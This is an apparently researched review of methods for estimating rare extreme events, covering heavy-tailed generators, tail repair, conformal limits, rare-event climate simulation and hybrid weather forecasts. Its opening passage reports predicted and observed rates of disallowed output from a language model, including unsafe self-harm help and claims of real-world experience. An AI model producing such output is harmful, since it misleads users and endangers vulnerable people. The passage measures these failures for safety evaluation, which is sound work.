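| Claiming real-world experiences | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 |

Predictions for two earlier releases showed a similar tendency. Across all three releases, 18 of 27 predictions for nine kinds of disallowed content were too low and eight were too high.

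Changes in what users asked explain little of the largest errors. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations, most of the largest discrepancies remained, so the simulation must have differed from real use. They suspect the cause was the software that generated the replies, which they have since changed. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. These findings apply to successive versions of a similar product, and the researchers warn that a large change in a model's capabilities might affect the predictions much more.

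The predictions were still informative. Among failures whose rate changed by at least 1.5-fold between releases, the method correctly predicted whether they would become more or less common 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, it was no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Williams and colleagues also revised the predictions after release, though before looking at the observed rates.

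The comparison excluded business customers and coding agents, whose failures could do more damage. Simulating an agent is harder because its actions depend on files and services outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate those tools' responses. When that model had access to the original conversation, the code and records of past tool use, a GPT-5.4 judge could no longer distinguish simulated from real work. But the judge might miss a rare malfunction that triggers a failure.

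Even the rarest misbehaviour in the comparison occurred about twice in 100,000 replies, so the results do not show how well the method would predict a one-in-10-million catastrophe. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing one, while a billion real conversations would contain about 100. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling riskier conversations and correcting for it, as in importance sampling. But they note that this would not be enough if a new model can do things that conversations with the old one never required.

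## Can extreme value theory repair a model's tail?

Extreme value theory can make a generator's tail heavier, and in published tests the repaired tail is usually closer to the true one. But most repairs depend on a shape parameter, γ, estimated from a small number of extremes. Several also assume that the largest events follow the same pattern as moderate ones. Tests on real data have mostly covered extremes already in the record, so there is little evidence on how well the repairs extrapolate beyond it.

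Developers can change the noise or the data before training, add a special last layer to the network, change what the model optimizes, or correct the finished samples.

### Heavy-tailed noise

The most direct way around the Lipschitz theorem is to give the network heavy-tailed noise. Pareto GAN and Student-t normalizing flows both do this. Heavy-tailed diffusion models replace Gaussian noise with Student-t or similar noise throughout training.

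One noise distribution cannot suit variables with different tails, because a Lipschitz network tends to give all its outputs the same γ as the noise. Suppose one loss has γ = 0.4 and another has γ = 0.2. Between the 1-in-100 and 1-in-10,000 levels, the first should grow about 6.3-fold and the second about 2.5-fold. If the noise has γ = 0.3, both grow about fourfold in the model, which understates the first loss and overstates the second.

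Giving each variable its own noise helps only if the network keeps the noises separate. If the second loss includes a tenth of the first loss's noise, and both noises follow exact power laws, that contribution dominates the second loss beyond about the 1-in-100,000 level. *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* (Hickling and Prangle, 2024) describes a method that estimates γ for each variable and keeps those with normal tails separate throughout the network, but heavy-tailed variables with different γ can still mix.

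Heavy-tailed noise also makes training harder. Very large inputs can produce very large gradients, so a few extreme draws can disrupt the learning of everything else. Hickling and Prangle showed this in a simple regression network and in flows.

A heavy-tailed model can also produce plausible extremes without having learned them from the data. *Radial Tail Repair* (Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello, 2026) compared two heavy-tailed diffusion models with copies that had every network parameter set to zero. With 150 variables, the Student-t model's far tail was nearly the same with or without a trained network, so its extremes came from the noise and the sampling procedure. Both models did learn from the data when there was only one variable, the size of US wildfires, and the number of training samples was the same (25,000). The problem therefore seems to be due more to a shortage of extremes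 in high dimensions than to the design of the models.

Fassina and colleagues use heavy-tailed noise only for the starting point. They add a moderate amount of normal noise to the data, train a Student-t flow to imitate the result, and let an ordinary diffusion model remove the noise. On a target with γ = 1/3, this reproduced the tail much better than starting from normal noise. It also made ordinary values more accurate, because the probability missing from the tail had ended up in the middle of the distribution. The error there fell from 0.074 to 0.012 at the lowest noise level they tried. But they tested tails only in two dimensions.

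### Transforming the variables

Developers can instead remove the heavy tails from the data before training and restore them afterwards. COMET flows, which Hickling and Prangle review, fit a smooth curve to the middle of each variable's distribution and a GPD to its highest and lowest 5%. These fits convert every value to a probability between 0 and 1. A flow learns how the probabilities vary together, and the fits then convert its output back to the original units. Each variable has its own γ, so a model of rainfall and wind can give them different tails.

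However, Hickling and Prangle proved that a COMET flow's output does not have a power-law tail. The flow ends in a logistic function, which converts a large value $y$ to an exceedance probability of roughly $e^{-y}$. A fitted GPD with positive γ converts that probability to a loss that grows like $e^{\gamma y}$. If $y$ has a normal tail, the loss has a lognormal tail, which is heavy but has a limiting γ of zero.

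Tail annealing uses a fixed function instead of a fitted GPD. Pachebat converts each heavy-tailed value $x$ to

$$\phi(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\,\ln(1+|x|),$$

trains a flow-matching model (a close relative of a diffusion model) on the results, and reverses the conversion after sampling. The conversion turns a power-law tail into an exponential one whatever γ is, so an error in the estimated γ doesn't change the formula. The name refers to the path from data to noise. When the data's weight along that path falls to $a$, the corresponding value in the original units is roughly $x^a$ times some noise, and its shape parameter is $a\gamma$. The tail therefore gets lighter gradually.

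This method has a similar limit. If the network is Lipschitz and starts from normal noise, its output has at most a normal-type tail before the final conversion and at most a lognormal tail after it. But a lognormal tail can follow a power law much further than a normal one. In the earlier example, the target was $P(X > x) = x^{-3}$, and the model matched it exactly up to the 1-in-10,000 level, then continued in a straight line. The next table shows what changes if the model continues in a straight line in logarithms instead.

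| Chance of exceeding | Correct value | Straight line in original units | Straight line in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 51 | 84 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | 86 | 435 |

The conversion distorts variables with light tails for no benefit, so Pachebat applies it only where the estimated γ exceeds 0.25. An accurate estimate would exclude the Venezuelan rain gauge, whose γ is 0.12, and the model would then make that gauge's tail too thin. The reverse conversion also magnifies errors, so a network output that is too high by 0.5 makes a large loss 65% too high.

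### Output layers with adjustable tails

Hickling and Prangle start from normal noise and put the heavy tail in the last layer, so no extreme values pass through the rest of the network. For a positive input $z$, their layer computes

$$R(z) = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{\lambda}\Big[\big(2(1-\Phi(z))\big)^{-\lambda} - 1\Big],$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Negative inputs go through a mirror image of this formula with their own λ, so crashes and booms can have different tails. The quantity $2(1-\Phi(z))$ is the chance that standard normal noise exceeds $z$ in size. If the input is exactly standard normal, the values above μ follow a GPD with shape λ.

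The rest of the network affects the tail too. If it stretches large noise values by 10%, the final shape parameter γ is about 1.21λ, because the logarithm of a normal tail probability grows in magnitude with the square of the distance from the mean. An analyst therefore can't read γ from the last layer alone.

Pachebat compared these approaches on simulated data with known tails. In each dataset, 70% of the variables had power-law tails, with γ between 0.4 and 0.67, and the rest were normal. The table gives the median error in the 99% expected shortfall (ES) of the heavy-tailed variables.

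| Method | 10 variables | 100 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Student-t noise | 41.5% | 70.5% |
| Adjustable layer, λ learned with the network | 49.4% | 68.0% |
| Adjustable layer, λ estimated first and then fixed | 88.0% | 81.7% |
| Tail annealing | 22.8% | 27.0% |

Tail annealing clearly did best, although this is its developer's own benchmark and an error of more than 20% is still large. Estimating the tails first and then holding them fixed gave the worst results, so a separate extreme value fit doesn't always help a generator. The adjustable layers reproduced the normal variables better than tail annealing did. With 50 or 100 variables, they were also slightly better at reproducing which variables are extreme together.

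Which method was more reliable also depended on the number of variables. At γ = 0.67, Pachebat counted a run as a failure if its average Wasserstein distance on the heavy-tailed variables exceeded 1. With 100 variables, 59% of the Student-t runs failed, compared with only 2% of the tail-annealing runs. With 10 variables, 14% of the tail-annealing runs failed, compared with 8% of the Student-t runs.

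### Fine-tuning on the largest samples

Another option is to move a model's output toward the data with a penalty for getting the extremes wrong. Gamage and colleagues minimize

$$D(Q, P) + w\,\big(\mathrm{ES}_P - \mathrm{ES}_Q\big)^2,$$

where $P$ is the data, $Q$ is the set of generated samples, $D$ measures the overall difference between them, and $w$ is a weight. They call the ES conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) and compute it from the sizes of the samples. If the generated extremes are too small on average, each step pushes them outward. A second force, which a neural network estimates, reduces the overall difference. The process stops when the samples have almost stopped moving.

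The method needs neither the original model's code nor an estimate of γ. Gamage and colleagues applied it to the output of seven generators on four datasets. It reduced overall errors 14-fold and tail errors 9.8-fold on average, and 55 of the 56 error measures improved. On the Ohio basin river flows, tail errors fell 5.4-fold.

These results show how well the method fits the record but give little evidence about extrapolation. Gamage and colleagues measured the errors against the same observations that the samples had moved toward, so a method that copied the data would have had no error. The tail score covered levels from 95% to 99.9%, and about one of the 1,182 monthly observations in the financial dataset lies beyond the 99.9% level.

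The penalty also relies on very few extremes, because its level is set so that the ES averages roughly the three largest observations. For a power law with γ = 0.5, the top of the 90% range for a sample's largest value is 7.6 times the bottom. The penalty could therefore make a model overstate risk if the record includes an unusually large disaster, or understate it if the record has no large disaster.

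The far tail also keeps its original shape. The penalty pushes all extreme samples outward by about the same distance, and the strength of the second force is capped, so after any finite number of steps every sample has moved a limited distance, which cannot change γ. A light-tailed generator would match the observed extremes better but still have a light tail beyond them.

Finally, the method moves a given set of samples and leaves the generator unchanged. In the experiments, that set was the same size as the record, so the river-flow output amounted to another 20 years of daily data. An analyst looking for a 1,000-year flood in the output would have to run the method on a much larger set.

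### Stretching the largest samples

Radial tail repair corrects a finished model's samples without retraining it. It separates each sample into a size, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values, and a direction, which gives the proportions of those values. Cherkaoui and colleagues then correct only the largest sizes:

1. They measure the sizes and directions of 5,000 real and 5,000 generated samples.
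2. They look for a threshold $u$ above which size and direction seem independent in both sets. Their search covers roughly the largest 6% to 30% of samples.
3. They fit a power law to the sizes above $u$ in each set.
4. They replace each generated size with the one that has the same exceedance probability under the fit to the real data.
5. They multiply the new size by the original direction.

If the real data have shape γ and a fraction $\pi$ of sizes above $u$, and the generated data have $\hat\gamma$ and $\hat\pi$, a generated size $r$ becomes

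$$T(r) = u\left(\frac{\pi}{\hat\pi}\right)^{\gamma}\left(\frac{r}{u}\right)^{\gamma/\hat\gamma}.$$

The correction increases gradually between $u$ and $1.25u$, which avoids a jump at the threshold. It can only make samples larger, so it can't correct a generator that produces too many extremes.

Suppose an insurer simulates wind and flood losses in millions of dollars. The threshold is 10, and 10% of the real sizes and 10% of the generated sizes exceed it. The fitted γ is 0.4 for the real data and 0.2 for the generated data, so the full correction is $T(r) = r^2/10$.

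| Generated wind and flood losses | Size | Corrected size | Corrected losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 and 4 |
| 9.6 and 7.2 | 12 | 14.1 | 11.3 and 8.5 |
| 12 and 9 | 15 | 22.5 | 18 and 13.5 |
| 7 and 24 | 25 | 62.5 | 17.5 and 60 |

The result is sensitive to γ. An estimate of 0.5 instead of 0.4 would raise the last size from 62.5 to 99, and an estimate of 0.3 would lower it to 40. Cherkaoui and colleagues require at least 300 samples above the threshold, which reduces the standard error of a γ of 0.4 to about 0.02. But a low threshold may include sizes that don't yet follow a power law. Cherkaoui and colleagues proved that the relative error of the correction shrinks as both the threshold and the number of samples above it grow, but increases with the logarithm of the size.

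This guarantee assumes that the generator also has a power-law tail. The diffusion models in the paper's main tests start from normal noise and probably have light tails. Raising a light-tailed size to a fixed power makes it larger, but its limiting γ stays at zero. Suppose the amounts by which the insurer's generated sizes exceed the threshold follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 2.4. A power-law fit to those sizes would still give a γ of about 0.2, so the correction would be the same as before.

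| Chance of exceeding | Generated size | Stretched size | Correct size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15.5 | 24 | 25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 21 | 44 | 63 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 27 | 71 | 158 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 32 | 103 | 398 |

Stretching almost removes the error near the threshold and reduces it further out, but the 1-in-100,000 size is still about a quarter of what it should be.

Cherkaoui and colleagues found that the correction greatly improved the tails in two simulated datasets with 150 variables, where the uncorrected models were reasonably accurate up to about the 1-in-10,000 level. It also improved the tails of hourly rainfall in two datasets, one for 150 cities in the eastern United States and one for 150 in the west. Both rainfall tests stopped at the 1-in-1,000 level, which a city's rainfall exceeds about nine times a year. The researchers assigned hours to the training and test sets at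 random, so hours from the same storm could be in both. For wildfires, the correction made some of the rarest fires too common. All these results come from a single run.

### Redrawing sizes from a power law

Splicing discards the generated sizes and draws new ones from the fitted power law, as the stress-scenario generator SSGEN does. This gives the far tail the intended γ even if the generator is light-tailed. In *An Extreme Value Perspective on Learning Stress Laws*, Gupta and Deo (2026) keep the real data below a threshold and train a GAN only on the directions of the observations above it. Directions have a limited range, so an ordinary generator can learn them without producing a heavy tail.

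Gupta and Deo proved that the ratio of the true density to the spliced density approaches 1 everywhere as the threshold rises, provided that a power law governs the tail and the density settles into a stable pattern across directions. The proof assumes that the analyst knows γ and the distribution of directions above the threshold. In practice, the analyst has to estimate both from data, and raising the threshold leaves less data for estimating them.

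The version for lighter tails, such as those of the normal distribution, guarantees only that the ratio of the logarithms of the estimated and true probabilities approaches 1. An estimate of $10^{-9}$ for a probability of $10^{-10}$ overstates the risk tenfold, yet gives a ratio of 0.9.

To test the heavy-tailed version, Gupta and Deo simulated 1,000 observations of ten heavy-tailed risks and used the largest 100 to estimate a portfolio's losses. The table covers 1,000 repetitions of this test.

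| Level | True ES | Median estimate | Range of 95% of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.33 | 4.47 | 3.81 to 5.24 |
| 99% | 8.13 | 8.59 | 6.51 to 11.29 |
| 99.9% | 18.66 | 21.85 | 12.81 to 37.27 |

At 99.9%, the median estimate was 17% too high, and individual estimates ranged from about a third below the true value to twice the true value. This range doesn't include variation between training runs, because the GAN was trained only once.

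The method reproduced well how stress in one portfolio affects another. When the first portfolio's loss passed its 99% VaR, the estimated probabilities for the second were wrong by at most 5.8 percentage points on average, compared with 15.1 for a fitted Student-t model and 27.0 for a fresh sample of 1,000 observations.

The choice of threshold can matter a lot. In a preliminary test with 20 risks, Gupta and Deo found that using the largest 10% of observations instead of the largest 20% raised the error in the 95% ES from 6.7% to 23.3%. Fewer observations made the directions harder to learn.

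### When the largest events are different

Both stretching and splicing keep the directions of moderately extreme events, which can be wrong for the largest events if those have different causes. Suppose 95% of the storms above an insurer's threshold are thunderstorms with γ = 0.1 and 5% are hurricanes with γ = 0.4. About 90% of storms with losses above twice the threshold are then hurricanes. Splicing would keep the hurricane share at 5%, so most of the largest storms it produced would have the proportions of wind and flood damage typical of thunderstorms. A single power law fitted to all the storms would have a γ of about 0.115 and underestimate the frequency of losses above twice the threshold by a factor of four.

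Gupta and Deo acknowledge that their method may fail when different processes dominate at different levels. The independence test in radial tail repair could detect the problem, since size and direction are related in this example, but only if the data include enough hurricanes.

Keeping the directions can also overstate joint disasters, as in the earlier example of wind and flood losses with normal dependence. Such losses need a different model, such as one that describes how large one loss is when the other is extreme and lets the link between them weaken as the losses grow.

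The same problem affects variables whose tails differ in shape. Stretching a sample multiplies all its values by the same factor, so a correction for heavy-tailed rainfall would also multiply temperature, which has a finite upper limit, and could make the day hotter than is physically possible. Even a sample containing only rainfall could become unrealistic. Scaling up a storm 2.5-fold also scales up the drizzle at its edge 2.5-fold, and the calculation doesn't include a limit on how much water the air could supply.

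Analysts can avoid some of these errors by transforming each variable separately. This can keep each variable within an upper limit, as the GPD does when γ is negative, but it does not ensure that the values could occur together.

### Prediction intervals beyond the data

Extreme value theory can also extend conformal prediction, which earlier widened language models' ranges using past errors. For an upper limit on a river's flow, the analyst records by how much each of $n$ past flows exceeded its forecast. If the new limit may fail with probability $\varepsilon$, the analyst adds the past error with rank

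$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil,$$

counting from the smallest. The limit then holds with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, averaged over all forecasts, provided that the new case is exchangeable with the old ones.

With 999 past forecasts and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the rank is 999, so the analyst adds the largest error on record. If $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(n+1)$, the rank is $n+1$, but there are only $n$ errors. The method can then guarantee only an infinite limit, which is useless for designing a flood wall.

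The extension fits a GPD to the largest errors and uses its quantile instead. Suppose 50 of the 999 errors exceed 100 cubic metres per second, and the fit above that level has a scale of 50 and γ = 0.2. For $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the analyst adds

$$100 + \frac{50}{0.2}\left[\left(\frac{0.05}{0.0001}\right)^{0.2} - 1\right] \approx 716$$

cubic metres per second to the forecast.

This limit is finite, but it loses the original guarantee because it depends on the GPD being correct. With 50 errors above the threshold, the standard error of γ is about 0.17. Lowering or raising γ by that amount, with the scale fixed, would change the addition to about 440 or 1,310. The conformal guarantee also holds only on average over all days, so even a valid limit could fail much more often on days when an extreme flood is likely.

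## Can physical models and new extreme data fill the gap?

Physical models can fill part of the gap for weather, because they can simulate extremes missing from the record. In one test, an emulator guided 400 runs of a simple climate model well enough to estimate how often that model produces heat waves expected once in thousands of years. Retraining emulators on a few simulated extremes also looks promising, but its developers have published few details. For markets, epidemics and AI systems, analysts mostly lack a simulator they can trust for events more extreme than any on record.

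The statistical repairs in the previous section estimate the far tail from the shape of moderate extremes. A physical model instead simulates weather using equations for air, water and energy. These equations apply to unprecedented weather as well as ordinary weather, so the model can simulate a new disaster without examples of past ones. Its estimate of the tail can still be wrong because it simplifies clouds and soil.

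### Guiding a physical model towards extremes

The main obstacle is cost. Lancelin and colleagues note that an accurate estimate requires a simulation at least ten times as long as the return period, which is infeasible for a detailed climate model. Their method, AI+RES, combines an emulator with rare event sampling, which concentrates the computing on runs that seem to be heading for an extreme. To study week-long heat waves in the climate model PlaSim, they did the following:

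1. They started 400 runs of PlaSim from the same 2 July weather, with tiny differences that grew over time.
2. On 22 July, the emulator made 100 forecasts from each run for the week starting on 1 August. The average forecast temperature in the target region was the run's score.
3. They copied runs with high scores and dropped many with low scores, which kept the total at 400. Small changes to the copies made them diverge.
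4. They repeated the selection on 27 July and 1 August, then let PlaSim finish the week.
5. They counted the heat waves, giving each run a weight that undid the effect of the copying.

Let $\theta_i$ be the score of run $i$, measured in standard deviations from the average score. At the first selection, the expected number of copies of that run is

$$n_i = \frac{e^{C\theta_i}}{\text{average of } e^{C\theta} \text{ over all runs}},$$

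and each copy then has a weight of $1/n_i$. The constant $C$ sets how strict the selection is. With the value of 1.6 that Lancelin and colleagues used, and normally distributed scores, a run two standard deviations above average gets about seven copies. An average run has a 28% chance of surviving.

A simpler example shows why the probabilities stay correct. Suppose 20 of 100 runs look promising and get three copies each on average, while the other 80 get half a copy each. A promising run has a 5% chance of producing a heat wave, and the others have no chance of producing one.

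| Runs | Before selection | After selection | Weight of each | Heat waves expected | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promising | 20 | 60 | 1/3 | 3 | 1 |
| Others | 80 | 40 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted count gives a probability of 1 in 100, the same as without selection, but the analyst has three heat waves to study instead of one. Each later selection cancels the previous boost before applying a new one. If a run was boosted threefold and its next forecast is cool, the method will probably drop it.

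The emulator only chooses which runs to copy, and PlaSim produces all the weather. The weights correct for these choices, so poor emulator forecasts make the estimate noisier but do not bias it. The emulator could therefore help even though its own return periods were wrong for once-a-decade events.

A noisy method can still understate the tail in practice. The standard version of rare event sampling scores each run by its current temperature, which poorly predicts a heat wave more than a week away. Its estimates levelled off at return periods beyond about 100 years, falsely suggesting an upper limit on heat waves. Like the importance sampling described earlier, it is correct on average but can miss the rarest events in almost every attempt.

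### How much the guidance helps

Lancelin and colleagues checked AI+RES against 50,000 ordinary PlaSim runs. Its estimates agreed with those runs for France and the US Midwest, whereas 400 ordinary runs were accurate only up to return periods of about 50 years. The check is strong for 1,000-year heat waves, because the 50,000 runs should contain about 50 of them. It is much weaker for 10,000-year heat waves, because the runs should contain only about five, which gives the reference frequency a standard error of about 45%.

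For 10,000-year events, AI+RES found over 100 times as many heat waves as the same number of ordinary runs would. In the Midwest, it also cut the runs needed for a given precision by a factor of over 100. In France, that factor peaked at 25 for 2,500-year events and fell to 10 for the rarest events. Lancelin and colleagues think the fall is probably due to chance, because they estimated the precision from only ten repetitions. They suspect the method did worse overall in France because the emulator has no information about soil moisture.

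These factors leave out the emulator's computing time, which was substantial in this test. Each selected run needed 100 forecasts each of 17, 12 and 7 days, or 3,600 emulated days, to guide 37 days of PlaSim. The emulator was about ten times as fast as PlaSim on the hardware compared, so the forecasts would have taken roughly ten times as long as the runs they guided. For a detailed climate model that is 10,000 times slower than its emulator, the forecasts would add about 1% to the computing time.

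The return periods also have a narrower meaning than usual, because all the runs for a region started from the same 2 July weather. For France, Lancelin and colleagues chose the starting weather that had led to the hottest target week in 100 simulated years. A 1,000-year heat wave in this test is one with a 1-in-1,000 chance after that start, so a grid operator could not use the figure for an average summer. Starting the runs in spring would largely remove this dependence.

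More runs also cannot correct errors in PlaSim itself. *Rare event simulations, emulators, machine learning, and Bayesian GEV estimation* (Bouchet, Abbot and colleagues, 2026) describes a complementary approach that combines climate models with historical observations. Suppose the historical record gives a γ of −0.1 with a standard error of 0.1, and the models give −0.3 with a standard error of 0.05. Weighting the two by their precision gives −0.26. This estimate is more precise than either source alone, but it would inherit most of any error the models share.

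Unlike a fitted distribution, a physical simulation shows how an extreme develops. PlaSim produced unusually high pressure over the British Isles and low pressure over the Labrador Sea three days before the rare French heat waves, and AI+RES reproduced this pattern. Such sequences could help the French grid operator RTE, which took part in the research. According to École Polytechnique, heat makes power cables expand and hang closer to the ground, where they can start fires. However, some of the simulated heat waves are closely related because they branched from the same run. In the Midwest, the variety of simulated heat waves fell quickly beyond return periods of about 1,000 years.

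### Retraining on simulated extremes

Simulated extremes can also be used as training data. In a conference abstract, *Teaching AI weather models to forecast gray swan extreme events*, Pedram Hassanzadeh of the University of Chicago reports that a few samples from a physical model can be enough to retrain an emulator to forecast gray swans accurately. According to a press release carried by Smart Cities Dive (2026), as few as five cases can substantially improve a model.

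Neither source reports error rates or how closely the test events resembled the training examples. The group had not combined the two methods by April 2026, when Wikner and colleagues listed retraining on extremes from rare event sampling as a future step.

The new examples probably need to match the physics of the extreme events as well as their size. When Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed strong tropical cyclones from an emulator's training data, the remaining data still contained equally low pressures in storms outside the tropics. Those storms did not help the emulator predict strong tropical cyclones, because pressure and wind are related differently outside the tropics.

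Retraining could also make extremes too common. If an analyst adds five 1,000-year storms to 100 years of training data, the generator will produce such storms about every 20 years, 50 times too often. Training with the weights from rare event sampling would correct this. The problem is smaller for an emulator that learns what follows from a given state, but researchers would still need to check whether it starts turning ordinary storms into record-breaking ones.

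There is more detailed evidence that brief retraining can change a tail without erasing what a model learned before. Bouabid and colleagues trained their rainfall emulator for about 100,000 steps, then retrained it for 2,500 steps, each a tenth as large. In the climate model used for the original training, the heaviest daily rainfall of the year in the tropics increased by 3% per degree of warming. The retrained emulator gave 7.7%, compared with 6.6% in the high-resolution model it was meant to match. But the retraining used 66 years of simulated history rather than a handful of extremes.

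### Turning real hurricanes into worse ones

Researchers can also search directly for a disaster that nearly happened. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022 and hit Canada. They looked for small changes to the weather two days earlier that would have made the storm hit the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012.

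The researchers used NeuralGCM, which lets them calculate how each change to the starting conditions would affect the forecast. Over 1,000 rounds, they adjusted those conditions to lower the pressure near where Sandy made landfall, with a penalty for large changes. In the altered forecast, Fiona turned sharply west and reached a central pressure of 919 hPa, stronger than Sandy, whose minimum was 940 hPa. Four other hurricanes also became storms of this kind, with pressures of 922 to 936 hPa.

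The method yields plausible events but no probabilities, so an emergency planner could use one to test an evacuation plan, but an insurer could not use it to set a premium. When Hakim and Agrawal instead made 1,000 random changes of similar size to Fiona's starting conditions, no forecast came close to the altered storm. The severity also depends on the penalty, since making the penalty ten times as strong weakened the storm to 950 hPa and removing it strengthened the storm to 896 hPa.

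The physics also needs checking. The model's grid was too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane, which may be why changes to the surrounding weather mattered more than changes to the storm. Versions of NeuralGCM with finer grids produced a similar but slightly weaker storm, at 927 to 929 hPa. Hakim and Agrawal recommend repeating the test with a detailed conventional model.

### Hybrid forecasts

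Combining physical and learned models already measurably improves forecasts of particular days, for example by using a learned model to correct a physical forecast. Messori and colleagues cite a study in which this kind of correction reduced the root-mean-square error of wind gust forecasts by 47% for storms in the northeastern United States. Overly smooth forecasts can score well on this measure, so the result does not establish that forecasts of the strongest gusts became more accurate. The learned model is also trained on past storms, so its corrections may be unreliable for unprecedented ones.

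Another approach uses the learned model to predict large weather patterns, which it does well, and a physical model to predict the details. Messori and colleagues describe a case in which a regional physical model received the weather at its boundaries from Pangu-Weather instead of a conventional global model. This extended its useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain in the North China floods of July 2023 from three days ahead to 8.5. The gain is large, but it comes from one event chosen because it was extreme.

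Polichtchouk, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts*, tested such a combination on daily forecasts over 21 months. They continually pulled ECMWF's physical model towards a learned forecast, but only for patterns wider than about 2,000 km. The hybrid extended useful forecasts by up to 1.5 days in the tropics and 12 to 18 hours elsewhere, and used about 13% more computing. It also maintained or improved forecasts of extreme weather near the ground. Before Storm Amy in October 2025, ECMWF's purely learned model underestimated the strongest winds over western Scotland, while the hybrid came closest to the observed storm.

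The approach also works for ensembles. Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging*, found that it improved forecasts of cyclone tracks without making forecasts of storm intensity less accurate or reducing the ensemble's spread. Forecasts of weather near the ground improved by up to 15% when measured against ECMWF's own analysis, but typically by only 1–3% when measured against weather station observations.

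Even with better forecasts, a dam designer still needs a long simulation or a method such as AI+RES to estimate how often a flood will occur.

### Fields without a trusted simulator

Lancelin and colleagues suggest that AI+RES could work for any complex system that an emulator can imitate. The method would also apply to a simulated market or epidemic, but its estimates would be only as accurate as the simulator. Suppose a market simulator draws daily returns from a normal distribution, while real returns follow a Student-t with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation. Rare event sampling could show very precisely that the simulator produces a five-sigma fall once in 3.5 million days, but real falls of that size would occur about once in 620 days.

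Weather models are more trustworthy than market simulators for events more extreme than any on record, because much of their physics has been tested independently of past storms. Market simulators have no comparable laws for how traders behave in a panic, so modellers must infer that behaviour from the few panics on record. Epidemic models are somewhere in between, because the arithmetic of contagion is well understood but the properties of the next pathogen and people's reactions to it are not.

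Language models are a partial exception, because a developer can run the actual system instead of a simulation of it. The rare event methods described earlier do this, but they still depend on guesses about what users will ask.

Where no trusted simulator exists, analysts use stress scenarios. A bank can work out what would happen if its largest lender withdrew funding during a market crash, even if the two have never happened together. This may reveal that one event would cause several losses that the bank's models treat as unrelated. If the weakness is cheap to fix, the bank can fix it without knowing how likely the event is. But a scenario alone cannot give an expected shortfall or a fair premium, and passing these tests provides little reassurance about scenarios nobody considered.

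Experts can supply the missing probability and account for changes that past data do not reflect, such as a new laboratory technique. However, their estimates are hard to check and often far apart. In Parry and colleagues' survey, the lower and upper quartiles were 0.005% and 1%. Based on average losses, a safeguard that would prevent a $10 billion loss is worth up to $500,000 a year at the lower quartile and up to $100 million a year at the upper.
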